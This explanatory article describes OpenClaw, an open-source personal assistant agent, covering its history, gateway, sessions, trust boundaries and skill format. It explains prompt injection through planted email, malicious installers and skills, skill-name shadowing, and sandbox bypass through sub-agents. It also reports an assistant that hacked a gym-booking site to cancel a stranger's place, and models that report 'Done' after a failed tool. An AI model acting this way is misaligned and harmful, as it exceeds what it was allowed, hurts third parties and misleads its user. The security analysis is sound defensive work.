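# Open-source personal assistant agents and the security of their skills

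## What open-source personal assistant agents are

An open-source personal assistant agent is a program that connects a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to its user's computer and accounts so the model can carry out tasks there. The user installs the program on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine and sends it requests through an ordinary messaging app. Anyone may read, change and redistribute its code. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025. Its users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. Most skills come from people the user has never met.

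### From answering to acting

SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) compares OpenClaw to a "digital secretary". OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 describes an assistant that monitors a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. To do this, the program must be running when the email arrives, have standing access to the mailbox, and start the job without a request, since the parent doesn't yet know there is anything to ask about. A chatbot in a browser tab, by contrast, replies with text when the user types a question, and the user then does whatever the text recommends.

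According to the third-party guide Agentic AI, OpenClaw's always-running process includes a scheduler that can start a job once at a set time, at fixed intervals, or on a calendar pattern such as every weekday morning. All Things Open describes a developer whose agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while the developer slept.

The credentials matter as much as the schedule. An assistant that sends email holds a login to the mailbox, and the mail provider treats its messages as coming from the user. The same applies to calendars, shops and booking sites. Such an assistant can carry out actions that a chatbot could at most explain. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) posted the case of an OpenClaw assistant, running on Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, that hacked an Australian gym-booking website and cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting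 list. It then reported that its user had moved from fourth to third.

OpenClaw's assistant program runs on your machine, with your keys and your data, as the project describes, but the model it uses often runs on another company's servers. Setup in version 2.0 looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a password that lets one program use another's service) or a model already on the computer. Only the last option keeps all the data on the computer. With the others, the assistant sends whatever emails and files it reads for a task to the model company's servers as part of the request.

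### The working vocabulary

An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to pick the next step. For example, if the user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, the agent can search the mailbox, open the receipt, identify the iPad and send a reply. It acts through *tools*, which are functions that the software makes available to the model, such as one for searching mail and another for sending messages. A tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, is far more general because it lets the agent do almost anything the user can do on the machine.

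A *skill* is a folder centred on a file named SKILL.md, which explains how to do a task, mostly in plain language. The folder may also include scripts for the agent to run. A skill for school emails might list the senders to look for and the notices that deserve a message to the parent. Binns (2026), writing for an Australian research centre, mentions skills for organising files, scheduling appointments, trading on financial markets and automating one's dating. A *plugin* is code that the platform loads into itself, and it can add new tools. For example, a plugin gave OpenClaw the ability to receive messages through Google Chat.

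People can write skills themselves, have the agent write them, or download them from a *registry*, a public catalogue similar to a phone's app store. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub, and users can install a skill from it with a single command. All Things Open credits skills with turning early curiosity about OpenClaw into daily use. This seems plausible, since users don't have to explain how to handle a given calendar or shop if the assistant already has a skill for it.

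Two kinds of attack are common with these systems. One is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read as part of its work. Anyone who has the address can send mail to the inbox that receives school notices, and one such message might tell the assistant to forward the last bank statement to the sender. The model takes in the user's request and the email as the same kind of text, so it may follow the email's instructions instead of the user's. When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and advised people to use strong models, which lowers the risk without removing it.

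A *supply-chain attack* arrives inside something the victim chooses to install. In March 2026, *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) described a package on npm, the main public source of JavaScript software, that posed as an installer for OpenClaw. Running it installed a program that stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and message history, then gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Attackers have used skills on ClawHub in the same way.

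A *sandbox* limits what either attack can reach. It is an isolated environment in which a command can access only the files and networks someone has allowed. If a script for resizing holiday photos runs in a sandbox with only the photo folder and no internet connection, a hostile version of that script can ruin the photos but cannot read the user's tax returns or send anything out. OpenClaw supports sandboxes, but the user has to configure them. According to OpenClaw's README, the introductory file of its code, tools in the main session run directly on the host machine by default.

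### From a WhatsApp relay to a foundation

In less than four weeks, OpenClaw changed from a tool for relaying messages to a program meant to act on them. Willison traced its names through every version of the first line of its README. On 24 November 2025, that line introduced "Warelay", a command-line relay for WhatsApp messages. By 3 December the project was CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and by 19 December it was a "Personal AI Assistant".

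The project's name also changed several times. Steinberger first called it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, but gave that up after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. It became Clawdbot in January 2026, then Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Binns reports that while the name was changing, scammers launched a fake cryptocurrency under the old name, and its market value reached 16 million US dollars before Steinberger disowned it. The fraud needed no flaw in the software because many newcomers could not yet tell which uses of the lobster branding were genuine.

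OpenClaw became popular in about a week. According to *Agents Unleashed*, a post on Hacker News noted the project in late January. By the end of the month it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and Steinberger wrote that it had outgrown what one person could maintain. News that he was joining OpenAI came on 15 February. He said he did not want to build a large company and next aimed to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would take much more thought about safety. OpenClaw would pass to a foundation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep supporting it, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

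Volunteers ran the project before the foundation existed. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* portrayed them as struggling to keep up with demand while companies wanted something reliable. The foundation launched in July 2026 as an American non-profit with ten named staff members, six of them engineers. It keeps the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. In its launch post, OpenClaw compares its role to Switzerland's, as neutral ground for every model and laboratory. But Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", while working at OpenAI, where he leads a team on shared product improvements, and OpenAI is also a major donor. The largest donor, however, is the University of Michigan, and the Chinese company Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on security, stability and ClawHub.

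OpenClaw 2.0 (release 2026.8.1) came out on 31 August 2026. It simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and let several people share a session with one assistant. Until then, the project had usually put out a new version every day or two, for a total of 106 over 230 days. Version 2.0 took nearly seven weeks and combined more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. That was about half of all the pull requests OpenClaw had ever merged.

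Opinions differ on how much OpenClaw still matters. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* ranks its arrival with those of Linux, the iPhone and ChatGPT. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* says that what OpenClaw made famous is now available everywhere. These views are compatible, and if Techzine is right, the security questions OpenClaw raised have spread along with its features.

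### How many people use it

Nobody has published a reliable count of users, and the way OpenClaw collects data makes one hard to produce. Installations check daily for updates, but the project says these checks don't identify the user, the device or the installation. OpenClaw collects statistics on which features people use only if the operator, the person who installs and configures the software, turns them on. The project has designed a count of installations but had not switched it on when it described the plan, and it warns that the count would measure "not people or engagement".

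The most quoted figure is the number of GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that anyone with an account can add without installing anything. OpenClaw had 196,000 stars by 15 February 2026, according to Willison, and 372,800 on 19 May, according to Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). It had 394,500 by mid-November, according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). Growth slowed from roughly 6,000 stars a day in the first half of February to about 80 a day between mid-September and mid-November. Attention has moved on, but the maintainers merged 31,660 pull requests in those same two months (around 500 a day), about as many as in the project's entire history up to version 2.0.

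Downloads are only a slightly better measure of use. Snyk's *openclaw* (2026) reported an average of 1.6 million npm downloads a week around April, and DepScope's *openclaw* (2026) reported 3.06 million a week in June. Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains that such numbers mislead because they count package installs, and one automated system can install the same package thousands of times. Daily installs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million during one week in May 2026, then fell straight back. OpenClaw releases a new version every day or two, which must inflate its total further, since one person who keeps up with the updates downloads the package again each time. In July the foundation wrote of "4.5 million new claws being born every week" without saying what it was counting. The figure may come from npm downloads, which are of the same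 order.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, provides a narrower measure. In a snapshot of 24 August, CodeSOTA (2026) recorded 2.4 million requests from OpenClaw over 30 days, or about 80,000 a day. The number of people behind these requests is smaller, because a single task can take many requests, but the count leaves out anyone who connects directly to a model company. Counts of people are modest, with 2,390 code contributors by November and nearly 30,000 sign-ups for the project's meetings by July. The number of regular users is probably well above the contributor and sign-up counts but well below what the download counts suggest.

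### The alternatives

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is OpenClaw's closest rival in popularity. It had 254,000 stars to OpenClaw's 392,000, according to an October 2026 social media post reproduced by Trendshift. NanoClaw, by the developer Gavriel Cohen, is a much smaller program built around stronger isolation (Koetsier, *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*). ZeroClaw packs the whole assistant into one program written in Rust and, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*, connects to more than 70 model providers and 30 messaging channels. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is more a wrapper than a competitor, since it installs OpenClaw itself with one command, along with NVIDIA's open models and a runtime meant to contain it.

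Large companies have also adopted the design. Microsoft built its workplace agent Scout on OpenClaw's code. Meta says it wrote its closed assistant Muse from scratch, but its product chief Nat Friedman acknowledged in September that OpenClaw had heavily inspired Muse, according to Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026). A weakness in the design may therefore affect people who have never heard of OpenClaw.

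The foundation promises its users an assistant that "answers to you and you alone". Skills make that promise harder to keep. When someone installs a skill from ClawHub, the agent follows instructions written by a stranger, who usually only wants to be helpful. Unless someone has set up more limited access for those instructions, the agent follows them with the same shell, files and logins that it uses for its owner's requests.

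## How a message becomes an action

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw the Telegram message "move my dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon". If all goes well, the calendar changes and a confirmation appears in the chat. In between, ordinary code determines whether to accept the sender, which conversation the message belongs to, what the model gets to read, and whether to carry out what the model requests. This code follows rules the operator can change. The model determines only what to request and how to word the reply.

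### Checking the sender

The message first reaches the *gateway*, OpenClaw's always-running process. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the gateway holds the connections to messaging apps, the configuration and the credentials, and provides the interface for controlling the whole system. OpenClaw recommends one gateway per computer. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect to it, and it does not listen for outside connections until the operator has set up a working login. The October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security* lists an exception for container images, prepackaged copies of the software that listen for outside connections by default.

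A *channel* is the part of OpenClaw that handles one messaging app. The Telegram channel passes on the text with details such as the sender's account number and whether the chat is private or a group. The gateway checks the sender before the message reaches any model. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* listed four policies for private messages. The default, pairing, sends strangers a code and ignores what they wrote until the operator approves them. The allowlist policy blocks everyone who is not on a list. The open policy admits anybody, but only if the operator also adds a wildcard to the allowlist. The disabled policy ignores all private messages.

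According to OpenClaw, a pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests. The operator approves a sender by typing a command that includes the code. If the gateway has no owner yet, the first person approved this way becomes its owner, who can use privileged commands and answer requests for permission to run shell commands. No one but the owner can use the agent's tools for scheduling jobs or managing the gateway, whatever the other settings. Later approvals only let people chat. A user who tests a new installation by pairing a friend's account first may therefore make the friend its owner.

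Approval in a private chat doesn't carry over to groups. For a group message, the gateway first checks whether the group and the sender are on the relevant lists, then whether the message mentions the agent. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it doesn't get an unlisted sender past the first check. A few workplace channels, such as ClickClack, trust every member of the workspace by default.

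All these checks identify an account, not the person using it, so anyone who picks up the user's unlocked phone can also move the dentist appointment.

### Finding the right conversation

OpenClaw's *Multi-Agent Routing* explains that one gateway can run several agents, each with its own files, login profiles and conversations. The operator writes rules called *bindings* that assign messages to agents, for example by sending everything from one Telegram account to a work agent. An independent guide, also titled *Multi-Agent Routing*, describes eight levels of priority for these rules and says the first match determines which agent gets the message. Most personal installations presumably have one agent, which gets every message.

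The gateway also has to pick a *session*, a conversation with its own stored history. It finds the right history using a *session key*, a label built from where the message came from. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Session management*, all private messages go to one main session, whichever app they come from, while each group has its own session and each scheduled job starts a new one. Sharing one session across apps is convenient for a single user. Someone who asks about the dentist on Telegram can write "actually, make it Friday" on WhatsApp an hour later, and the agent will have the earlier exchange.

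With two users, the same default puts both people's messages into one history. The `dmScope` setting can separate them, and OpenClaw recommends the value that gives each combination of app and sender its own session. By July, the command-line setup program was writing that value into new configurations that didn't set one. Two installations of the same version may therefore behave differently, depending on how their operators set them up.

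The gateway runs one request at a time in each session so that two runs don't alter the same history at once. If a user writes "actually, make it Friday" while the agent is still handling a request for Thursday, a queue setting determines whether the gateway adds the correction to the current run, saves it for later or interrupts the run. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* also describes a safeguard that stops a run from writing outdated entries into the transcript after a newer run has replaced it.

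### From the prompt to the calendar

The gateway now assembles the prompt, the full text that the model receives. It combines OpenClaw's basic instructions, a list of available skills, standing instructions and notes from the agent's files, the session's history and the new message. Some of the agent's memory is stored in text files that all its sessions share, so the prompt can include a note from a months-old conversation, such as one saying that the user works on Thursday mornings. An optional setting also lets the agent retrieve relevant passages from its other private conversations. By default, the agent does not retrieve passages from group conversations or use retrieved passages in them. When a history grows too long for the model, OpenClaw compacts it.

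The gateway also filters tools. An operator can select a profile, such as one meant only for messaging, and forbid individual tools or groups of them. OpenClaw's July example of a cautious configuration removed access to the shell, files and scheduling. An agent with those settings could discuss the dentist appointment but not move it by running a calendar program from the command line.

The model then either writes a text reply or calls a tool. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, a tool call is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular values. OpenClaw's software checks that the values fit the tool's *schema*, which describes the inputs it accepts. A plugin can then inspect the call and block it, and if the operator has turned on exec approvals, a shell command may have to wait for permission. The command then runs on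 the gateway's computer, in a sandbox, or on another device.

A schema check catches malformed requests but not mistaken ones. If the user has two appointments on Tuesday and the model picks the wrong one, the request still passes because it is well formed. By default, the command then runs without anyone seeing it first.

Moving the appointment may take several tool calls. One might search the calendar for the dentist, another look for free time on Thursday, and a third change the entry. A short message can start a long chain of actions because the default time limit is 48 hours for each attempt with a given model. If the operator has configured a fallback model, that model gets another 48 hours.

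Finally, the gateway sends the model's closing text to the chat and saves the exchange. A direct request like this one requires a reply, and OpenClaw reports an error if the model produces nothing. But OpenClaw adds its own warning about a failed tool only when the user would otherwise get no reply. If the calendar program fails and the model still writes "Done", the user sees that message and won't learn of the failure without checking the calendar.

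A crash mid-run creates a related problem. If the gateway stops just after the agent emails the dentist, it may have no record of whether the email was sent. After a restart, the gateway instructs the agent to check any uncertain action before repeating it. This is sensible, but it again relies on the model to check properly.

### Whose words the model reads

A sender check controls who can start a run (*trigger authorisation* in OpenClaw's terms). Other people's words can still enter the prompt, which OpenClaw covers separately as *context visibility*.

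In a family group, the operator might approve a sister but not a cousin. If the cousin writes "assistant, post the door code here", nothing happens. But if the sister then replies to that message, mentions the agent and asks what the cousin means, the model by default also receives the cousin's message as quoted text. The operator can set `contextVisibility` to drop all text from people who aren't on the allowlist, or to drop all of it except one message that an approved sender explicitly quotes. The second option would still let the cousin's message through.

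OpenClaw treats a report of this behaviour as a suggestion for hardening the system unless the reporter also shows a way past one of its security boundaries. This fits the design, since the cousin never gained permission to command the agent. The distinction may be less reassuring to the family, because the model could still act on what it read.

The setting also covers only material that arrives with a chat message. To move the appointment, the agent might search the mailbox for the dentist's confirmation and read it. The dental practice is not on any allowlist, but its email is now in the prompt with the user's request. OpenClaw puts markers around such text to label it as untrusted, but the model can still follow instructions inside it.

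### Several agents on one gateway

OpenClaw's *Multi-Agent Routing* (2026) gives an example of a personal assistant that runs without a sandbox and a family bot that runs in one with read-only tools. A binding sends the family group's messages to the bot. The bot has no tool for deleting files, so nobody in the group can persuade it to delete one. OpenClaw also lets the operator make different skills visible to each agent.

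The separation is weaker than it looks if both agents run without a sandbox. The commercial guide OpenClaw Playbook points out that an agent's workspace is the folder where its commands start and doesn't limit which files they can reach. An agent with an ordinary shell can open files elsewhere on the computer, including another agent's.

Each agent's sessions are no longer fully isolated by default, so the independent guide's description from April is out of date. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of September, any agent with tools and no sandbox can list, read and search every other agent's sessions, and can send messages into them. By default, a sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those started from it, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. The personal assistant in the example can therefore read the family bot's conversations, but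 not the other way round.

OpenClaw's developers have changed their view of this reach. In February, a medium-severity entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), described the session tools' reach as broader than some operators of shared agents had intended. By September, OpenClaw documented gateway-wide reach as the default and closed reports about it without action. Operators who want to keep their agents apart must themselves limit the session tools' reach or turn off messages between agents. Even with those tools restricted, an agent with the messaging tool can by default write to other conversations and through other apps.

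An agent can also start a *sub-agent*, a background run with its own session. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* recommends these for long or slow jobs, such as checking several dental practices for free slots while the user continues the main conversation. When the sub-agent finishes, it posts its result in the chat that requested the work. By default in spring 2026, according to OpenClaw, an agent could start sub-agents only under its own identity, and sub-agents could not start more. If a session has to run in a sandbox, the sessions it starts must too. Otherwise, an agent could get around its sandbox by giving the job to a sub-agent outside it.

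### Commands on other devices

The gateway can also run commands on other machines. A *node* is a phone, computer or server that the operator has connected to the gateway so that agents can use it. For example, if the dentist's referral letter is on a laptop connected as a node, a Telegram message can lead the agent to run a command there and fetch the letter.

Nodes have a separate pairing process from the one for people. To connect a phone, the user can send the agent the command `/pair`, paste the setup code it returns into OpenClaw's phone app, and approve the request. The code contains the gateway's address and a short-lived token, so anyone who sees it while it is valid could try to connect their own device. A paired device needs a new approval for broader access.

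In May, OpenClaw described device pairing as manual by default. By September, the gateway could approve some machines automatically. It logs in to the new machine over SSH, a standard method of remote access, and approves the pairing request only if it finds exactly the same device key there. The key must therefore be in the operator's own account on a computer the operator controls, which makes automatic approval fairly safe for its purpose.

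Once the operator approves a device as a node, OpenClaw treats later commands on it as the operator's own, subject to the gateway's list of permitted commands and the node's own approval rules. Pairing a work laptop with a home assistant therefore lets the assistant run commands on the laptop within those limits.

OpenClaw can also send coding work to temporary cloud machines, which it trusts much less. Each machine receives credentials that expire after ten minutes and holds no permanent login for the model provider or GitHub. The gateway forwards each machine's requests to the model and keeps the permanent transcript.

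### One gateway, one trust boundary

A *trust boundary* encloses the parties that a system trusts and doesn't defend from one another. OpenClaw draws one around each gateway. Everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's authority to use its tools, and anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator.

A user might approve their partner on Telegram and set up a separate session for each of them. The partner's chat doesn't contain the user's conversation history, but the agent answering the partner has the same calendar login. If the partner writes "cancel the dentist", the agent can cancel the user's appointment. The session key routes each message and selects which history to load, but it doesn't control what the sender can have the agent do with its logins.

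United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* argued in spring 2026 that OpenClaw "was designed for exactly one user" and that its default shared session exposes one person's history, files and API keys to another. Separate sessions keep one person's history out of another's prompt, but they don't protect files or keys, because both sessions use the same agent.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line so widely. To separate two people who share one agent, OpenClaw would have to give each their own logins and files, or rely on the model to refuse one person's requests for the other's data. The project expects the second approach to fail. Its stated order of defence is to decide who can talk to the agent, then limit where the agent can act, and only then consider the model, which it assumes someone can manipulate. The project describes most failures as "someone messaged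 the bot and the bot did what they asked."

Operators who misunderstand the arrangement bear the risk. OpenClaw closes vulnerability reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway, and reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a login, tool rule or sandbox. The project doesn't promise to protect operators who let strangers use a capable agent.

OpenClaw has changed its description of who belongs inside the boundary. In July it described a "single-user, personal-assistant model". By September it supported "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", and in October OpenClaw's *Team setup* explained how a team could use one gateway. People who don't trust each other still need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

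Hermes Agent's security policy, by contrast, states that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system". OpenClaw quotes this in a comparison with Hermes Agent and presents its own separation between a trusted gateway and untrusted execution as an advantage. But until an operator configures that separation, OpenClaw's shell commands run on the same computer as the gateway, so the two designs differ less in practice than in theory.

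### Sharing a session

Shared sessions in version 2.0 let several people use one agent. One colleague can start a session to plan a conference, and another can open it, read the history and tell the agent to book a different hotel. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, as of December, explains that each session permanently records its creator, has an owner whom people can change, and keeps a list of participants. Four settings (Shared, Read-only, Suggest and Draft) control what other signed-in people can do with the session.

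OpenClaw calls session ownership and visibility "usability features, not security boundaries", even though its gateway enforces many of the rules. A person with permission only to view a session cannot send messages in it. If someone removes a participant, the gateway stops the work that participant had started there. When someone accepts another person's suggestion, the agent treats it as a message from the person who accepted it and runs it with that person's access.

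These rules limit what each person can do through OpenClaw's interface, but they put much weaker limits on what the agent can do for someone allowed to instruct it. A colleague who can't find a session in the sidebar may still be able to learn about it by asking an agent, since an unsandboxed agent can read other users' transcripts by default. The conference planner's credentials and files are likewise available to anyone who can get the same agent to use them.

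OpenClaw's advice on keeping users' work private from one another is not entirely consistent. *Multi-user mode* offers separate agents as one solution for people who must not see each other's sessions or files. But under the default settings described in *Security trust model*, separate agents can read each other's sessions, so they provide this privacy only after the operator has restricted the session tools and each agent's file access. *Team setup* advises teams with guests to keep sensitive work in draft sessions, because guests with viewing rights can read every shared session, including tool output. But *Multi-user mode* describes drafts as a way to coordinate work, "not a security boundary", and administrators can always see them.

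Sharing also makes it harder to establish who asked for what. If two people write while the agent is working, OpenClaw may merge their messages into one turn, and the list of participants shows who contributed but not who wrote which words. Changing the owner makes the agent follow the new owner's personal instructions, even when somebody else is writing. If the new owner has told the agent to choose the cheapest hotel, a colleague who next asks for a booking may not get the one they expected.

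A session's creator or an administrator can also make the session public. Until they turn public access off, anyone with the web address can read the conversation without signing in, including messages added later, although OpenClaw withholds the full output of tools. Turning access off does not remove copies that readers have already saved.

Most of these features are recent. In July, OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* was a short description of who had created a session and who was watching it. By December it also covered assigned owners, invitations, personal model accounts and public links. Both versions opened with the same warning, word for word, against relying on any of the labels in the sidebar for real separation.

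## How a skill is written, loaded and followed

For each message, OpenClaw's gateway assembles a prompt that includes a list of available skills. Anthropic recommends writing a skill "when you keep pasting the same instructions" into a chat. The following is a complete skill for a user whose photos are often too large to email.

```
---
name: photo-shrink
description: Make smaller copies of photos. Use when photos are too big to email.
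metadata:
  openclaw:
    requires:
      bins: ["magick"]
---
If the user has not named a folder, ask for one.
Run {baseDir}/scripts/shrink.sh on it. The script saves small
copies in a new subfolder and leaves the originals alone.
If the disk is nearly full, make room first.
Tell the user how many copies you made.
```

This text is the SKILL.md file. The same folder contains `shrink.sh`, a short script that does the resizing.

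### The header, the instructions and the other files

The lines between the two rows of dashes are the *header*, written in YAML, a simple format for labelled values. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, only the name and description are required. Agent Skills, the format's website, limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024. It also defines optional fields, including ones for the licence and compatibility, and `metadata` for anything else.

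OpenClaw reads a skill's requirements from `metadata`. In the example, `bins` names `magick`, a program that must be on the computer. A skill that uses an online service might instead require an *environment variable* (a named value that programs can read), such as `GEMINI_API_KEY` for Google's Gemini. An author can also require a particular operating system or OpenClaw setting.

The instructions come after the header and are written in ordinary language. Authors usually put scripts in a subfolder called `scripts`, longer documents in `references`, and templates in `assets`. A skill for tax returns could keep each year's rates in a separate reference file, so that the model opens only the one for the relevant year.

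The format comes from Anthropic, which introduced skills for Claude in October 2025. Anthropic later published it as an open standard so that one skill would work on many platforms (*Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*). Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* now offers skills for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Gemini, Goose and OpenClaw, among others. Google Cloud's *Frontmatter* lists nearly the same header fields for skills in Google's service. Someone who publishes a skill therefore can't know which agent will load it or what tools that agent will have.

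### Finding and filtering skills

As of November 2026, OpenClaw looked for skills in these places, with the highest priority first:

| Priority | Source | Agents that can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The `skills` folder in an agent's workspace | That agent |
| 2 | The `.agents/skills` folder in the same workspace | That agent |
| 3 | The user's personal `.agents/skills` folder | Every agent, in a standard installation |
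| 4 | A shared folder that OpenClaw manages | Every agent |
| 5 | Skills an agent wrote for itself | That agent |
| 6 | Skills shipped with OpenClaw | Every agent, except for a few reserved for a system agent |
| 7 | Extra folders the operator has added, and skills from plugins | Every agent |

If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw loads the one with the higher priority. This lets a user adapt one of OpenClaw's own skills by putting an edited copy in the workspace. But a skill's author chooses its name in the header, and a skill installed from ClawHub goes by default into the workspace, which has the highest priority. A stranger's skill named `gemini` would therefore replace the `gemini` skill that ships with OpenClaw. When a workspace skill replaces one of its own, OpenClaw logs a warning but still loads the replacement.

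In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when skills share a name, a company-wide skill overrides a personal one, which overrides one stored with a project. According to Anthropic, skills from plugins get a prefix, so their names never clash with those of other skills. In OpenClaw, each skill in the personal libraries on shared gateways has a permanent ID, so two people can give their skills the same name.

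Next, OpenClaw checks the requirements in the header. If `magick` is missing, `photo-shrink` stays installed but OpenClaw does not tell the model about it. *D7 SKILL是什麼* (yeelongma, 2026) counted 66 skills on one OpenClaw installation in September 2026, with 1 ready to use, 31 needing setup and 34 disabled. These checks prevent failures but do not test whether a skill is safe. A skill that lists no requirements passes automatically, and an author can set `always` to skip every check except the one for the operating system.

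If the operator has stored an API key for a skill, OpenClaw adds it to the environment of its own process at the start of a run, before the model has chosen a skill, and removes it at the end. So a key for an image service is apparently present even while the agent is shrinking photos. The key doesn't reach a sandbox unless the operator passes it in separately.

The operator can also give each agent its own list of skills, which replaces the default list. An empty list leaves the agent with no skills from the shared folders or its workspace. If neither list exists, the agent gets every skill OpenClaw finds for it.

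These lists help keep an agent focused, but they are a weak security measure. They match on the name in the header, so they also allow a replacement skill with the same name. OpenClaw also warns that such a list is "not a host shell authorization boundary". An agent with an ordinary shell can open the folder of a skill that isn't on its list and run the scripts inside.

### From one line in the prompt to a command

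A skill that passes all this gets a short entry in the prompt with its name, description and location. By OpenClaw's formula, the entry for `photo-shrink` takes a little under 60 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models process. The instructions stay on the disk until they are needed. Agent Skills calls this "progressive disclosure" and divides it into three stages. The agent loads names and descriptions during discovery, reads the full instructions during activation, and follows them during execution.

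OpenClaw sets the list of skills when a session starts and updates it on the next turn if someone changes a skill. If the list is too long for the space, OpenClaw shortens or drops descriptions before it leaves out any skills. Since v2026.10.1, released in October, agents have been able to search for installed skills that didn't fit.

Suppose the user now writes, "The photos in Pictures/play are too big to email to Grandma." The model chooses a skill from the descriptions alone, so a badly described skill may never get used. yeelongma advises authors to include phrases that users type in the description, and reports that the model's choice becomes less accurate as the number of skills grows. The user can select the skill directly by typing `$photo-shrink` in the message.

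The model calls `skills_read`, a tool that returns the whole SKILL.md. Nothing on the computer has changed yet. After reading the instructions, the model calls the shell tool to run `shrink.sh` on Pictures/play. OpenClaw puts this call through the same tool filters, schema check and exec approvals (if the operator has turned those on) as any other command. The script reports 34 new files, and the model replies that it has made 34 smaller copies.

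The model may read a skill's script as well as run it. Anthropic's documentation describes a bundled script as "executed, not loaded", meaning that its code doesn't enter the prompt. But in an informal test in October 2026, rulestack's *When a Claude Code skill's reference.md and scripts actually load* found that the model had also read the script in 13 of the 16 runs that executed it. The test covered only one script on one agent, but it suggests that a comment inside a script can influence the model much as the main instructions do.

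### Requested, allowed and performed

A skill has no permissions of its own. Installing `photo-shrink` gives the agent instructions for using a shell, but if the agent had no shell before, it still has none. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, distinguishes between what a skill's text contains, what the host's rules permit, and what an agent actually runs. (The *host* is the agent software and the computer it runs on.) The paper points out that the same text can therefore carry different capabilities on different machines.

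How an agent follows the vague line in the example, "If the disk is nearly full, make room first", depends on what it can do. An agent that can read files but can't change them or run commands can only explain how to free up space. An agent whose commands run in a sandbox containing just the photo folder can make the copies, and the worst it can do to make room is delete photos. Under OpenClaw's default settings, commands run on the computer itself with the user's access, so the agent might delete old backups or the only copy of a wedding video.

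Even with that access, most runs would delete nothing, because the disk has space or the model asks first. To learn what happened in a particular run, the user needs the record of the agent's tool calls, since the SKILL.md contains only what the author requested and the configuration only what the operator allowed.

Authors rarely declare their requests in the header. Xiong and Zhang wrote a program to search the skills listed in June for signs of 12 kinds of privileged capability, such as running shell commands, using credentials or deleting data. It found 153,986 signs, of which only 450 came from header fields. The rest came from patterns in the text, such as web addresses and blocks of shell code. Neither kind of match shows that an agent ever acted on the text. OpenClaw doesn't limit a skill to what its header lists, so anyone who wants to know what a skill might lead an agent to do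 has to read the whole folder.

Some hosts let a skill's header grant permissions. In Claude Code, an author can list tools under `allowed-tools`, and the agent can then use them without asking the user while the skill is active. Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access" this way. If the skill is stored in a project folder, the field takes effect only after the user agrees to trust that folder. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't list `allowed-tools` among the fields OpenClaw uses.

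A skill can also cause an action without the model deciding on it. In Claude Code, a skill's author can include a shell command in the text that the software runs before the model reads anything, and the model sees only the output. The operator can turn this off. In OpenClaw, an author can set up a slash command that sends whatever the user types after it straight to a tool. An OpenClaw header can also include instructions for installing a missing program, even by downloading it from a web address. A checksum, a code for verifying that the download is the expected file, is optional. These features are consistent with the general rule, because the skill's extra power comes from the host acting on what the author wrote.

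### How a skill differs from a software package

Like a skill, a software package has no authority of its own and runs with the access of whoever starts it. But its code determines what it does with a given input, so a careful reviewer can read `shrink.sh` and work out what it will do to any folder of photos.

The instruction "make room first" doesn't specify how, so models may follow it in different ways. One might empty the trash, another might delete old downloads, and another might stop and ask. Xiong and Zhang write that a library provides code for other programs to call, whereas the instructions in a skill shape how an agent selects and orders its actions.

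A skill's effect can therefore change even when its files stay the same. In *Improving skill-creator*, Anthropic suggests repeating a skill's tests after a model update, partly because a newer model may do the task just as well without the skill. A checksum can prove that SKILL.md is the version a reviewer approved, but a newer model may still interpret it differently.

A skill can also be safer than a script because a model reads its instructions. If the user names a folder of scanned contracts by mistake, the model may flag the mistake, while `shrink.sh` would process the files regardless. I expect this to catch some honest mistakes, but the model can miss others, so it can't replace limits on what the agent can access.

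### Plugins and MCP servers

Unlike a skill, a plugin can give an agent new abilities, because its code runs as part of the gateway. For example, ClawHub's *RADAAR* plugin adds 94 tools for managing social media accounts, including ones for scheduling posts and answering messages. Its last installation step is to restart the gateway.

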